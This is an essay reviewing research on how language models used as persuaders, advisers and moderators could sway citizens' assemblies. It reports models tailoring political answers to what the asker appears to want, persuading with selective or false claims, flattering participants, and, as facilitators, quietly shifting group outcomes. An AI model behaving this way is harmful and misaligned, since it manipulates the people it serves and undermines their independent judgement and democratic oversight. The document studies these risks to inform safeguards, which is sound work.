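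Researchers have partly measured the effect of a model using more information than members can check. Participants could not recognise inaccurate claims, and the models' lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger with people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for those who knew more). Access to a search engine or an expert might help members, but these participants had to judge claims during a conversation of a few minutes.

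Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that human persuaders did not become less effective over successive conversations, so fatigue does not explain the models' lead. The idea that a model gains from never getting tired is only an inference. Fatigue might matter over a three-day assembly, but so might the kind of distrust that built up in the quiz.

A model can also address every member separately and at the same time. This is technically easy, and the hiring experiment included a version that messaged each member privately, but none of these studies measured the effect of one persuader trying to persuade a whole assembly. The danger is that members could hear different arguments for the same conclusion and have no chance to compare them. A human advocate could try this too, but wouldn't have enough time to reach every member.

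Another untested idea is that models have an advantage because a person who keeps arguing risks annoying people she will see again, and a model does not. But persistence may not work very well. In Chen and colleagues' transcripts, challenging or rebutting the other person was associated with smaller changes of opinion. This is weak evidence, because people who resist may provoke more rebuttals.

### Assistants and interviewers that favour one side

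A model can change a person's view before the assembly meets. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues showed that writing assistants that favour one side of an issue can shift the views of the people who write with them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) tested message suggestions in live political discussions among groups of three or four, whose members could change groups after each round. Such suggestions can affect who talks to whom by making people less likely to sort themselves by opinion, a change that many organisers would welcome.

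Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a test closer to a delegate's interview. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be either more positive about it or balanced. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This effect is smaller than that of open persuasion but about five times that of eight weeks of covert persuasion, because everyone in this test discussed the subject.

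An interview for an AI delegate has the same structure, because the person discusses a particular issue with a model that seems to be there to help. If the model's questions favor one side, the person may adopt that side's view, which the delegate then records. The person would approve the delegate's statement, and comparing the delegate with its principal would show no error. The satisfaction ratings that Anthis and colleagues collected would not reveal this shift either. To detect it, researchers would have to ask people for their views both before and after the interview, and randomly assign them to different interviewers.

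Instructions to the model might reduce the risk. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a model to help people think before a group discussion. The prompt instructs the model to ask once for the main reason behind a view, and not to ask for more reasons on the same side. Repeated requests for supporting reasons could lead people to talk themselves into a firmer position.

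### Persuasion by true facts

If a model changes members' minds by telling them something true and relevant that they did not know, deliberation has worked as intended. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that AI persuasion could leave people better informed. They say that a fair judgment of it depends on what it replaces, since much political advocacy is also selective or misleading.

The quiz results support part of this reply. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and dropped to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, with accuracy at 78.0% and 62.4% respectively. An AI delegate argues the side its principal chooses, and the principal may be wrong. Assemblies handle the same problem with human advocates by inviting speakers from opposing sides, but this would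 work less well if a model had no equally capable opponent.

True claims can also mislead when they are selective. In the Snohomish debate on error rates, a model could have described real emergencies that software mishandled and left out those that human operators mishandled. Every statement would pass a fact check, but members could still end up further from the view they would hold after full consideration.

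Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a test of whether language models influence opinions in a good way. Researchers used the changes of opinion in four national Deliberative Polls, with 2,460 participants, as a standard of good influence. They then had more than 4,000 Americans discuss the same topics with one of six models. The models moved opinions in broadly the same direction as the polls had, and by less than models do in studies that tell them to persuade. This is encouraging for models that simply discuss a question, provided that opinions in the polls changed mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. Luskin and colleagues' results fit that assumption but do not prove it. The study also provides little evidence about delegates instructed to argue for one side.

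### Labelling a speaker as AI

Organisers could tell members which speakers are models, hoping to make members more careful. The evidence so far suggests that this does little to reduce persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though they did not test labels themselves. According to Liu and colleagues, people and models influenced Havin and Kleinman's participants about equally, even when participants knew which was which. The bot that added missing arguments still broadened discussions when the researchers disclosed that it was AI.

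In the GPT-4 debates, participants who faced the model recognised it as an AI about three times out of four. Those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who did not. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine, but also that good arguments may have led participants to suspect that their opponent was an AI.

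There is some contrary evidence. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI. This reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group, which is when an assembly would need it most. The quiz takers' growing distrust of Claude also suggests that people respond more to a speaker's record than to its identity.

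A label might therefore work better if it gave members specific information to act on, such as whose side the model was instructed to argue, how many of its earlier claims proved false, or which other delegates run on the same model. These experiments did not test such labels.

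## Influence through expert information

Members of an assembly know that an advocate wants to change their minds. They have less reason to be wary of an expert invited by the organisers to explain the subject, though the expert may influence the result just as much. A language model that answers members' questions takes on part of the expert's role. Some members will probably consult one even if the organisers do not provide one, since *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most political use of chatbots is already practical, such as asking what a policy means or having a document summarised.

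### How experts enter an assembly

In the autumn and winter of 2013–14, three citizens' juries in Scotland, with 47 members in total, discussed onshore wind farms. A supervisory board drew up the list of possible witnesses. Each jury heard five: one to give neutral background, two in favour of wind farms and two against. The witnesses gave talks of 10 to 15 minutes, took questions, and later answered the remaining ones by email. They were absent on the second day, when two organisers acted as "information officers", looking up facts for the jurors and occasionally challenging a consensus that seemed too easy.

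Whoever chooses the witnesses has some control over what members learn, but the choice also depends on who is available. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses for the three juries, and all seven were men. Some assemblies let members choose. Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik report in *The Experts the People Want* that members of the 2025 Dutch climate assembly decided, as far as possible, which information and experts they wanted. This limits the organisers' power, but people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may pick witnesses who agree with them.

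When researchers interviewed the Scottish witnesses, all seven considered their own evidence sound and doubted the others' evidence. Jurors and other witnesses also questioned whether the neutral witness was neutral. One complaint was that "there's nobody to cross-examine him", which would apply equally to a chatbot.

Experts have even more influence when they help to design the options or write the recommendations. Both happened in the two cases compared in *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* (van Beek, Mouter and colleagues, 2024). In the Irish Citizens' Assembly, experts gave live presentations and members deliberated face to face. In a Dutch online exercise, more than 10,000 people compared climate policies using experts' estimates of their effects. The Irish format could add to the experts' authority by giving them a privileged place in the proceedings.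 The Dutch tool could hide the experts' choices by presenting the results of those choices as facts. A chatbot resembles the Dutch tool because members see an answer but not the decisions about what to include in it.

### How much experts sway members

Newig's review of 92 empirical studies, *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, found substantial evidence that experts influence both deliberation and recommendations. Newig does not regard this as a problem in itself, since informing members is the experts' job. The influence is strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the selection of experts is narrow or secretive. Members judge more independently when they have plenty of time, competing experts and neutral moderators.

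An online mini-public in Finland in March 2021 tested part of this by experiment. Seventy people spent a weekend discussing restrictions to contain COVID-19. Half questioned a lawyer and a social scientist on Saturday and two health experts on Sunday, and the other half questioned them in the reverse order. The organisers expected the health experts to increase support for restrictions and the lawyer and social scientist to reduce it. They also expected whichever pair came first to have the more lasting effect.

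The study found no systematic effect of the experts' field or the order in which the groups heard them. After the first day, the group that had heard the health experts became more supportive of binding rules over recommendations, but this shift reversed after it heard the other pair of experts. The changes in the two groups' support for restrictions, measured on a scale from 0 to 50, differed by less than one point on each day.

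With only 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. No group deliberated without experts, so the experiment cannot show how much the experts influenced members overall. Its result is compatible with Newig's review, because the Finnish members heard competing experts and wrote the questions themselves. The temporary shift on Saturday suggests that the change might have lasted if members had never heard the second pair of experts.

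Newig identifies five ways experts exert influence: framing, deference to authority, gaps in information, agenda-setting and how moderators handle expert input. All five could work differently when the expert is a language model.

### Framing, when each member gets a different answer

Framing an issue means selecting the concepts and considerations through which people understand it. The Finnish lawyer and social scientist emphasised basic rights and inequality, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules. Everyone in a group heard the same answers and could discuss them afterwards, whereas a chatbot can frame the same issue differently for each member.

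Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured how much a model's answers depend on who is asking. They asked six models, all from 2025 or earlier, 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, and changed only the introduction.

| What the asker said | Share of questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
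|---|---|
| Nothing about themselves | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The models also seemed to treat an anonymous asker as left-leaning. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer such a person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. An organiser who tests a chatbot with a list of anonymous questions may therefore see quite different answers from the ones a conservative member will get.

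Members can get tailored answers without announcing their politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on 450 invented news events. Some prompts included a profile of the user's political type, some a first-person opinion, and some both. Both kinds of information shifted the models' stances, but a model sensitive to one was not necessarily sensitive to the other. Giving a model its own political persona changed its starting position but had little effect on how far it moved towards the user, so a chatbot with a centrist character might still tailor its answers. Organisers can avoid giving an adviser the notes from a member's delegate interview, but they cannot stop members from revealing their opinions in their questions.

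These studies tested requests for views and commentary, and a question with a documented answer leaves less room for tailoring. But if two Snohomish County members with opposite views had each asked whether software should question 911 callers, and each had received a sympathetic answer, both would have returned to the discussion thinking that a neutral source agreed with them. If such answers pushed the two sides apart by equal amounts, the measure of domination used for Deliberative Polls would not detect the effect.

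Models also have leanings that do not depend on the user. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by having them write texts such as speeches and policy briefs on 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. On 77 issues, most of the texts from OpenAI's model were balanced, while on 50 issues, most of Grok 4.3's texts argued only in favor of the proposal. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal, but this may partly reflect the prompts, since even a "neutral" one could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

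An assembly usually has one subject, and balance across 107 issues does little to ensure balance on that one. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok's average position was 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), while the other five models averaged about 0. An assembly on that question would get noticeably different advice depending on which model the organisers chose.

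Removing the chatbot would not give members neutral information, because web search is slanted too. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, audited four search engines and two models before the 2024 European and American elections. In Europe, search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than polls, past results or media coverage would explain. In the United States, Google favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters, and other search engines favoured those that mattered more to Democrats. The systems they audited are now old.

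### Deference without credentials

People often judge experts by their qualifications and manner as well as by their evidence. One analysis of the Irish assembly found that effective communication, combined with other conditions such as speakers repeating each other's proposals, helped explain which climate proposals members adopted. A language model has no qualifications for members to check, but it communicates well on almost any subject.

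When deciding how far to discount the Scottish witnesses, jurors could also take into account that all three who spoke in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. A chatbot's answers depend on the company that trained it and on whoever wrote its instructions, but neither appears in the conversation.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right answer after a chatbot had given them a wrong one. People who understood chatbots better or were more confident did better in that situation. Making the chatbot warmer had no significant effect. When the chatbot was right, however, people who trusted it more did better, so a general warning to distrust it would also do some harm. Assembly members would benefit more from knowing which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

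### Errors that only one member hears

Language models appear to be less accurate on local questions, which are what many assemblies discuss, than on federal ones. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services and rules in the United States, Canada and Australia. Their average accuracy fell from 66% on federal questions to 57% on local ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right overall, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

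These figures probably exaggerate the danger today. Stronger models have come out since, and an answer counted only if it picked exactly the right options out of eight. In the benchmark's analysis, 72% of the failures came from problems with retrieving sources rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. Organisers could prevent many of these failures by giving the model the relevant documents, but they would still need to check its answers. New York City's official MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told business owners that they could fire employees who reported harassment.

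Even a low error rate produces errors that are hard to catch if every member has a private conversation with a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) checked 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations and found that about 96% were accurate. Three quarters of the conversations contained no inaccurate claim, but in 83 of them more than a fifth of the claims were inaccurate. If the 29 Snohomish members had each had one such conversation, about seven would have read at least one false or doubtful claim, probably without anyone else seeing it. The paper also found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot if they know that its purpose is to persuade.

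A witness who makes a mistake in front of the whole assembly misleads everybody at once, but an opposing witness or a well-informed member can correct it. When a model makes a mistake while answering one member privately, it misleads only her at first, but she may then repeat it to the others as something she looked up. They have only her summary and cannot tell whether the model made the mistake or she did.

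### Who decides what members learn

Human experts influence the agenda by choosing what to present. With a chatbot, members set more of the agenda themselves by asking questions. This may give them more autonomy, but they can miss issues they have not thought to ask about.

In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) tested a way to combine the two. They asked 200 people to imagine living in a fictional city that planned to redesign a street, with more bike lanes and greenery and less parking. Everyone received the same briefing, either as text and pictures or as a narrated 360-degree video. They then talked to two chatbots that drew on the same facts about the project. "Flo" answered factual questions, and "Gustavo" asked participants to consider trade-offs and other people's perspectives. Afterwards, participants voted on the plan.

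The briefing was based on official documents for a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, and like them it mentioned neither cost nor construction time. The researchers gave the chatbots both facts, but only 36% of participants asked Flo about the cost and 15% about the timing, so most people voted without information that was available to all of them. In a public hearing, one person's question about cost would have informed the whole room. But an organiser who read the chatbot logs could have seen the gap in the briefing and fixed it for everyone.

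The chatbots were useful because participants could ask about things the briefing did not cover. Three quarters of their questions about the briefing's topics went beyond its material, and some were very specific, such as whether the new trees would root properly. The models rarely added to the facts they were given, and what they added was correct. Supplying vetted documents therefore seems to work, though some participants found Flo's answers too limited.

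Although the chatbots' answers were accurate, participants disagreed about whether the chatbots were fair. Some thought they were neutral, while others compared them to a "salesperson" for the project. Eight people complained, without being asked about it, that the chatbots agreed with or flattered them too much. The study cannot show whether the chatbots changed anyone's vote, because every participant had access to them and at least 95% of both groups approved the plan. It also did not test how long people remembered what they had learned. Hausladen and colleagues cite a trial of BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures, in which the gains in knowledge had vanished a week later. An assembly that meets over several weekends would need to repeat important information before the vote.

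Private chats with a language model also change Newig's last mechanism, the moderators' handling of expert input. In Finland, moderators helped small groups agree on questions and then put them to the experts. In Scotland, the information officers chose which passages of evidence to bring back into the discussion. Such people can distort the exchange, but they can also notice when an expert has misunderstood a question. In a private chat, the model interprets the question, selects the evidence and explains it, and only the member who asked can notice a misunderstanding.

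### Advisers that argue with each other

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) argues for replacing human experts with language models in assemblies of elected representatives. The models would advise, and only people would deliberate and vote. Human experts are scarce, often hard to understand and sometimes tied to an industry or a political cause. A model is available at any time, explains things in plain language and can draw on several disciplines at once. Špecián worries less about invented facts than about selective or slanted advice that imposes the developers' values on the assembly.

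According to this argument, members who consult a model privately can form an opinion before they hear everyone else's, which reduces the risk of groupthink. Deliberation should then expose many of the model's errors, and the rest should largely cancel out in the vote because they differ from member to member.

The last step works only if the errors are random, but members who all consult the same model would share its errors, as delegates do. Tailored answers cause a different problem, because each member's errors would tend to favour the view she already held. The vote might then reproduce the opinions members arrived with, which they would now hold more confidently.

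As well as relying on cancellation, Špecián proposes asking several independent models and treating agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. This should catch invented facts, which are likely to differ between models, but it is weaker against a slant that the models share. In the Swedish study, the positions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with those of the other five models. Agreement among them could mean that the evidence is clear, or that developers train their models in similar ways.

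The other safeguard is to build in disagreement, by having models debate each other or having one write a dissenting opinion on another's advice. Špecián takes this idea from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's work on human expert committees. A good dissent would show members the uncertainties and value judgments behind the advice. Models can argue for an assigned side. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked for texts against a proposal, 97% to 99% of the texts complied, as did 83% to 93% when they asked for texts in favour. An assembly could therefore get both sides from a single model, although both texts might leave out the same consideration.

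Two sides may also be too few. Most of the Scottish witnesses thought that a debate between supporters and opponents oversimplified the issue. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a chatbot for studying proposed laws that responds differently depending on which of several perspectives the user selects. Such a tool could show members more than two positions. But if members choose for themselves, some may consult only the perspective they like best. The instructions in the chatbot's trial asked participants to use different ones.

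The Finnish format suggests a way to avoid this. Small groups could write the questions, models with opposing instructions could answer them in front of everyone, and human witnesses could correct the answers immediately. Every member would then hear the same claims and the objections to them. The assembly would give up some of the private, unlimited access that makes model advisers attractive to Špecián, and it would still have to find the human witnesses.

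## Influence through moderating the discussion

A moderator can influence an assembly without expressing an opinion. She chooses who speaks next and for how long, sums up what the group has said, moves it on to the next question and closes the discussion. Whoever runs a question session with experts has similar power, deciding which question comes first and when to stop. A summary that leaves out an objection can make it seem that nobody holds it, and closing a discussion early helps whichever side is ahead. Moderators can also rule a subject out, as those in Snohomish County did with matters beyond the county's control.

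Some moderators influence the discussion less subtly. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe weekly meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends its money. One of the researchers attended and saw moderators interrupt, shout and arrange the agenda to suit themselves. The moderators also warned critics of the city government that their projects would get no funding.

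### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe held a national deliberation on its economic priorities, including how to use its oil revenue. Citizens met in 148 groups at 56 sites. The organisers randomly selected discussion leaders from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials and randomly assigned them to groups, with some leading more than one. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2007) used this random assignment to estimate how much leaders affected the outcomes. On many questions, the leader's identity explained over a third of the variation.

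A small invented example shows how they could calculate such a share. Three leaders run two groups each, and the groups report their support for a policy:

| Leader | First group | Second group | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The six groups average 55%. Squaring each group's distance from 55 and adding the results gives 550, the total variation. Replacing each group's figure with its leader's average and repeating the sum gives 400, so the leaders account for 400/550, or 73%, of the variation.

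Without random assignment, this figure would mean little, because leader A might have gone to two villages that already liked the policy. Random assignment makes the leader the only systematic reason for groups with the same leader to resemble each other.

Some resemblance will still arise by chance. If k leaders run n groups and have no influence, they will on average appear to explain (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variation. In the example that is 2/5, or 40%, so the 73% is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The share of over a third in São Tomé needs the same comparison with chance. Humphreys and colleagues published confidence intervals for it and a note on interpreting it.

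Every group had a leader, so even a share well above chance cannot show what the groups would have decided without one. Suppose the three leaders in the example had each raised support by 20 points. Without them, every figure in the table would be 20 points lower, but the differences between groups would be the same, and so would the share of 73%. The method measures differences between leaders, so it misses any influence they all exert equally.

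The share also does not show how leaders influenced the results. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) report in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* that Humphreys and colleagues considered three possibilities: leaders may persuade members, members may hold back views that the leader seems to dislike, or leaders may misreport what the group said. Humphreys and colleagues found that opinions moved toward the leaders' own preferences, but they recorded those preferences a week after the deliberation, by which time the groups could have influenced the leaders. They thought this unlikely because it would require leaders who were both very influential and very easily influenced.

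### Moderators who took sides

Spada and Vreeland controlled what moderators said. In 2007 they let 107 students on a politics course at Yale University choose their own coursework and exams by majority vote. The students met in 24 groups of about five, discussed each question for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot. The result bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

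A graduate student moderated each group. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others read out three short statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion, and nodded or shook their heads while students spoke. For example, one statement in favour of a single long paper was that coming up with ideas was the hardest part of writing and that three short papers would need three ideas.

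In groups with neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the long paper. Support was 20.5 points higher where the moderator argued for it. On the second question, 94% of students in the neutral groups preferred a midterm and a shorter final exam to one cumulative exam. That share was 19.8 points lower where the moderator argued for the cumulative exam. Moderators who argued for the more popular option had smaller and less certain effects, but they had fewer people to convince.

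In a group of five, 20 percentage points is one vote. The published significance tests understate the uncertainty because they treat the 107 students as independent, although members of a group heard the same moderator and one another. Still, the effect appeared on both questions, even though the moderators had complained that the script was too restrictive for them to have any influence.

The experiment cannot show whether this influence was undue. The moderators endorsed an option and argued for it at the same time, so the students may have deferred to the person in charge or may have found the arguments convincing. The scripts used information that the professor had already given everyone, which makes it less likely that students changed their minds because of new facts. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators had more influence when participants thought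 they had more expertise. If that holds for software, members who think a language model knows a lot may be especially open to its suggestions.

One of the moderators' neutral powers also affected the vote. In some randomly chosen groups, nobody could speak a second time until everyone had had a chance to speak once, and each turn had a time limit. On the coursework question, this rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator's advocacy did. On the exam question it had no significant effect, perhaps because too few students initially held the minority view. Software that only allocates speaking turns may therefore change what a group decides, even though the rule formally favours nobody and many people would welcome its protection for minorities.

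### Facilitators who kept their opinions to themselves

After Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur and colleagues ran a national Deliberative Poll on what to do with the revenue. Over two days, 383 people discussed the subject in 25 groups of about 15, each randomly matched with a facilitator. The researchers had recorded the facilitators' views beforehand. If facilitators pull people towards their own opinions, groups whose facilitator favoured exporting the gas should have come to support exports more than other groups did.

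Facilitators did not detectably pull participants toward their own views. When two facilitators' initial views differed by one point, their participants' final views differed by an average of 0.023 points, on scales where one point is roughly the standard deviation of public opinion at the start. The 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the study would probably have detected a strong pull.

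Sandefur and colleagues could not calculate the leaders' share of the variation the way it was calculated in São Tomé, because each facilitator led only one session on each topic, so the facilitator's effect could not be separated from the group's. But differences between groups were not statistically significant, which suggests that the facilitators and the other members together did little to set groups apart. The researchers also compared facilitators' views with written reports on the mood of each group. One of the two sets of reports showed a significant relationship, but those reports unexpectedly leaned away from the facilitator's own position.

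Several things could explain the contrast with the other two studies. Sandefur and colleagues credit facilitator training, balanced briefings, private questionnaires and no need to agree. But the Yale students also voted in secret and did not have to agree within their groups, so these two safeguards are not enough alone. A more obvious difference is that the Tanzanian facilitators were told to encourage people to speak and never to give an opinion, whereas the Yale moderators were told to argue. Tanzanian participants also had two days and heard competing experts, while the students had 15 minutes per question. The leaders in São Tomé were officials and civil society figures, whose views members may have known or guessed.

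A moderator's opinions therefore seem to do little harm if she keeps them to herself. This conclusion depends heavily on one study, co-written by the Deliberative Poll's inventor. It also doesn't account for habits that all the moderators share. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators, many of them trained in conflict resolution, may prefer consensus and unintentionally steer every group away from polarisation. Comparing these moderators with each other would not reveal this.

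### Software that shares out turns

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform has no human moderator. Groups of 8 to 15 people talk by video while the software manages the queue of speakers, moves the group through its agenda and privately prompts quiet members to speak. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The platform has no moderator character that talks to the group, because its designers wanted the members to run the conversation themselves.

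Finland's Citizens' Parliament compared this software with human moderators in November 2023. The organisers randomly assigned 671 people to discuss four citizens' initiatives face to face with a human moderator (200 people), on Zoom with a human moderator (234) or on the Stanford platform (237). More than 20 trained moderators worked both online and in person. The organisers told them to step in only if the discussion stalled, someone dominated it or stayed silent, or people were disrespectful.

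Jäske (2024), one of the researchers, presented average support for each initiative before and after the discussions, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Initiative | Face to face, human moderator | Online, human moderator | Online, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.7 to 6.7 (+1.0) | 5.4 to 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.5 to 6.2 (+0.7) |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 to 5.6 (+1.5) | 4.0 to 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 to 5.4 (+1.3) |
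| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.0 to 5.2 (−1.8) | 7.3 to 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.5 to 7.1 (−0.4) |
| Abolish the annual tax on diesel vehicles | 6.0 to 4.2 (−1.8) | 6.2 to 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.2 to 5.5 (−0.7) |

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that the degree of change differed slightly but that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. This is a fair summary for the two drug initiatives, where the automated groups moved slightly more than the human-moderated online groups, but it understates the difference on fuel prices. On that initiative, the automated groups moved less than a third as far as the human-moderated online groups and ended 1.2 points more favourable to the initiative.

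Jäske's figures are preliminary, and chance may explain part of the gap. If the gap is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Jäske notes that fuel taxation was technical and harder to discuss than drugs, so human moderators may have helped groups understand it. The knowledge test gives this some support. The share of correct answers rose from 31% to 51% in the automated groups and from 32% to 58% in the online groups with human moderators. Alternatively, the moderators may have shared a view on fuel taxes and revealed it. The larger shift would be an improvement in the first case and undue influence in the second, and the organisers could tell which had happened only if they knew the moderators' opinions, as the researchers in Tanzania did.

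Participants liked automated moderation least. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' final report, gives satisfaction rates of 95% for those who met face to face, 93% for those online with a human moderator and 83% for those online with automated moderation. According to Jäske, people in the automated groups also felt least listened to and least able to say what they really thought, and they rated the running of the discussion as the least even-handed. This is surprising, because the software applies the same rules to everyone. People may judge fairness partly by whether somebody notices that they want to speak or that another member keeps cutting them off. Jäske reports that the human moderators had plenty of work encouraging quiet members and restraining loud ones.

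Automated discussion appeals to organisers because of its cost. Herne, quoted by Lovio in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, calls it considerably less expensive and therefore viable. A ten-point loss in satisfaction may be acceptable if the alternative is no assembly. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held in a second randomised trial, conducted in Nepal with an audio-only version of the platform, despite greater technical difficulties.

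When the platform prompts a quiet member, it can also suggest the argument that the group has discussed least. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* also supplies missing arguments, but it posts them itself. The platform's prompt is private, so the others hear the argument from a fellow member and may not know that software suggested it. This probably widens the discussion, but it also gives influence to whoever decides which arguments the software looks for.

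### Language models that summarise and prompt

A language model can use all of a moderator's powers, including summing up. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 879 people, who divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time in a five-minute text chat. Each member then privately proposed a split, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

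The first experiment compared small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all released in 2025. The second, with 675 people, used only Google's model. In some rounds the model mainly summarised the discussion, in others it looked for and tried to correct problems such as digression or hasty agreement, and in the rest the group had no facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement within groups, but participants preferred having one.

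The facilitators also shifted the share of money that groups gave to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, although overall agreement stayed the same. An organiser who tracked only agreement would have missed this. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator had steered the result. The 5.5-point shift is likely to be partly luck, because it was the largest of many differences and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They also had no comparison with human facilitators, who might have steered the groups as much or more.

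Participants said they preferred a facilitator mainly because it made the discussion more inclusive. But neither the survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and people wrote slightly less when a model was present. The Finns, by contrast, felt less included with software that had no voice. A model that addresses people by name and thanks them for their views may make them feel heard without giving them a larger part in the discussion. Organisers who use satisfaction surveys to choose a moderator could therefore pick one that people like but that doesn't make the discussion fairer.

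Language models have done more to even out contributions on tasks where members hold different facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) compared human and AI facilitators in group decisions. Groups with the AI facilitator brought up more of the relevant facts than other groups, and their least active members contributed more. This fits the earlier hiring experiment, whereas the charity groups had no hidden facts to pool.

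The model in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment also wrote far more than the human facilitators. The humans sent an average of 9 messages of about 9 words each, while the model sent 7 messages of about 79 words each. The humans' messages totaled roughly 80 words, and the model's totaled roughly 550, which would take nearly four minutes to say aloud. The model also addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Calling on people by name may be why the quiet members spoke up, but it also gives the model a great deal of control over who speaks.

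Developers can train models to speak less when they moderate. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared a facilitator that had learned when to intervene with an expert baseline designed for each task, in almost 900 live sessions. The learned facilitator spoke 4.0 times per session, compared with 5.3 for the baseline, and used 29% fewer words, and participants rated their groups as equally productive. Uneven attention was a common complaint, and one participant thought the facilitator should have "targeted all participants for follow up instead of just one or two". People who had the learned facilitator tended to praise its patience and neutrality, although the share with no complaints was only 3.1% higher. A moderator that talks less may still have as much influence, since it can change the subject or end the debate in a few words.

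### The same moderator in every group

A large assembly needs many human moderators, but one language model could moderate all the groups. Its bias would then not cancel out between groups. The same would be true of a persuasive model that spoke at every table. The following discussion of the size of this effect is reasoning, not a finding, and its figures are only illustrations.

Suppose that an assembly has 12 groups of equal size, and call the number of points by which a moderator shifts her group's support for a proposal her bias. Some moderators push support up and others push it down, so the biases average zero across all possible moderators, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the 12 moderators' biases are independent, the standard deviation of their average is

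10 / √12 ≈ 2.9 points

If one model with a bias drawn from the same range moderates every group, the standard deviation remains 10 points. Suppose 74% of members would support a proposal under neutral moderation, and it needs 80% to pass. A typical error of 2.9 points in its favour would raise support to about 77%, and the proposal would still fail, but a typical error of 10 points would raise support to 84%, and it would pass.

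Human moderators are not fully independent either, because they often have the same training and similar backgrounds. The formula for delegates' correlated errors applies to their biases too, and taking its square root gives the typical biases in this table:

| Moderators of the 12 groups | Typical bias in the assembly's result | Typical spread between groups caused by moderators |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people with independent biases | 2.9 points | 10 points |
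| 12 people whose biases have a correlation of 0.3 | 6.0 points | 8.4 points |
| One model with the same bias everywhere | 10 points | 0 points |

The last column affects how easily organisers can detect a moderator's influence. When human moderators steer their groups in different directions, the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain. If each moderator runs several groups, organisers can also calculate how much of the variation comes from the moderators, as in São Tomé. If one model moderates every group, organisers have no other moderator to compare it with. The groups would also reach more similar results, and organisers might think the conclusion was sound because 12 separate groups had reached it.

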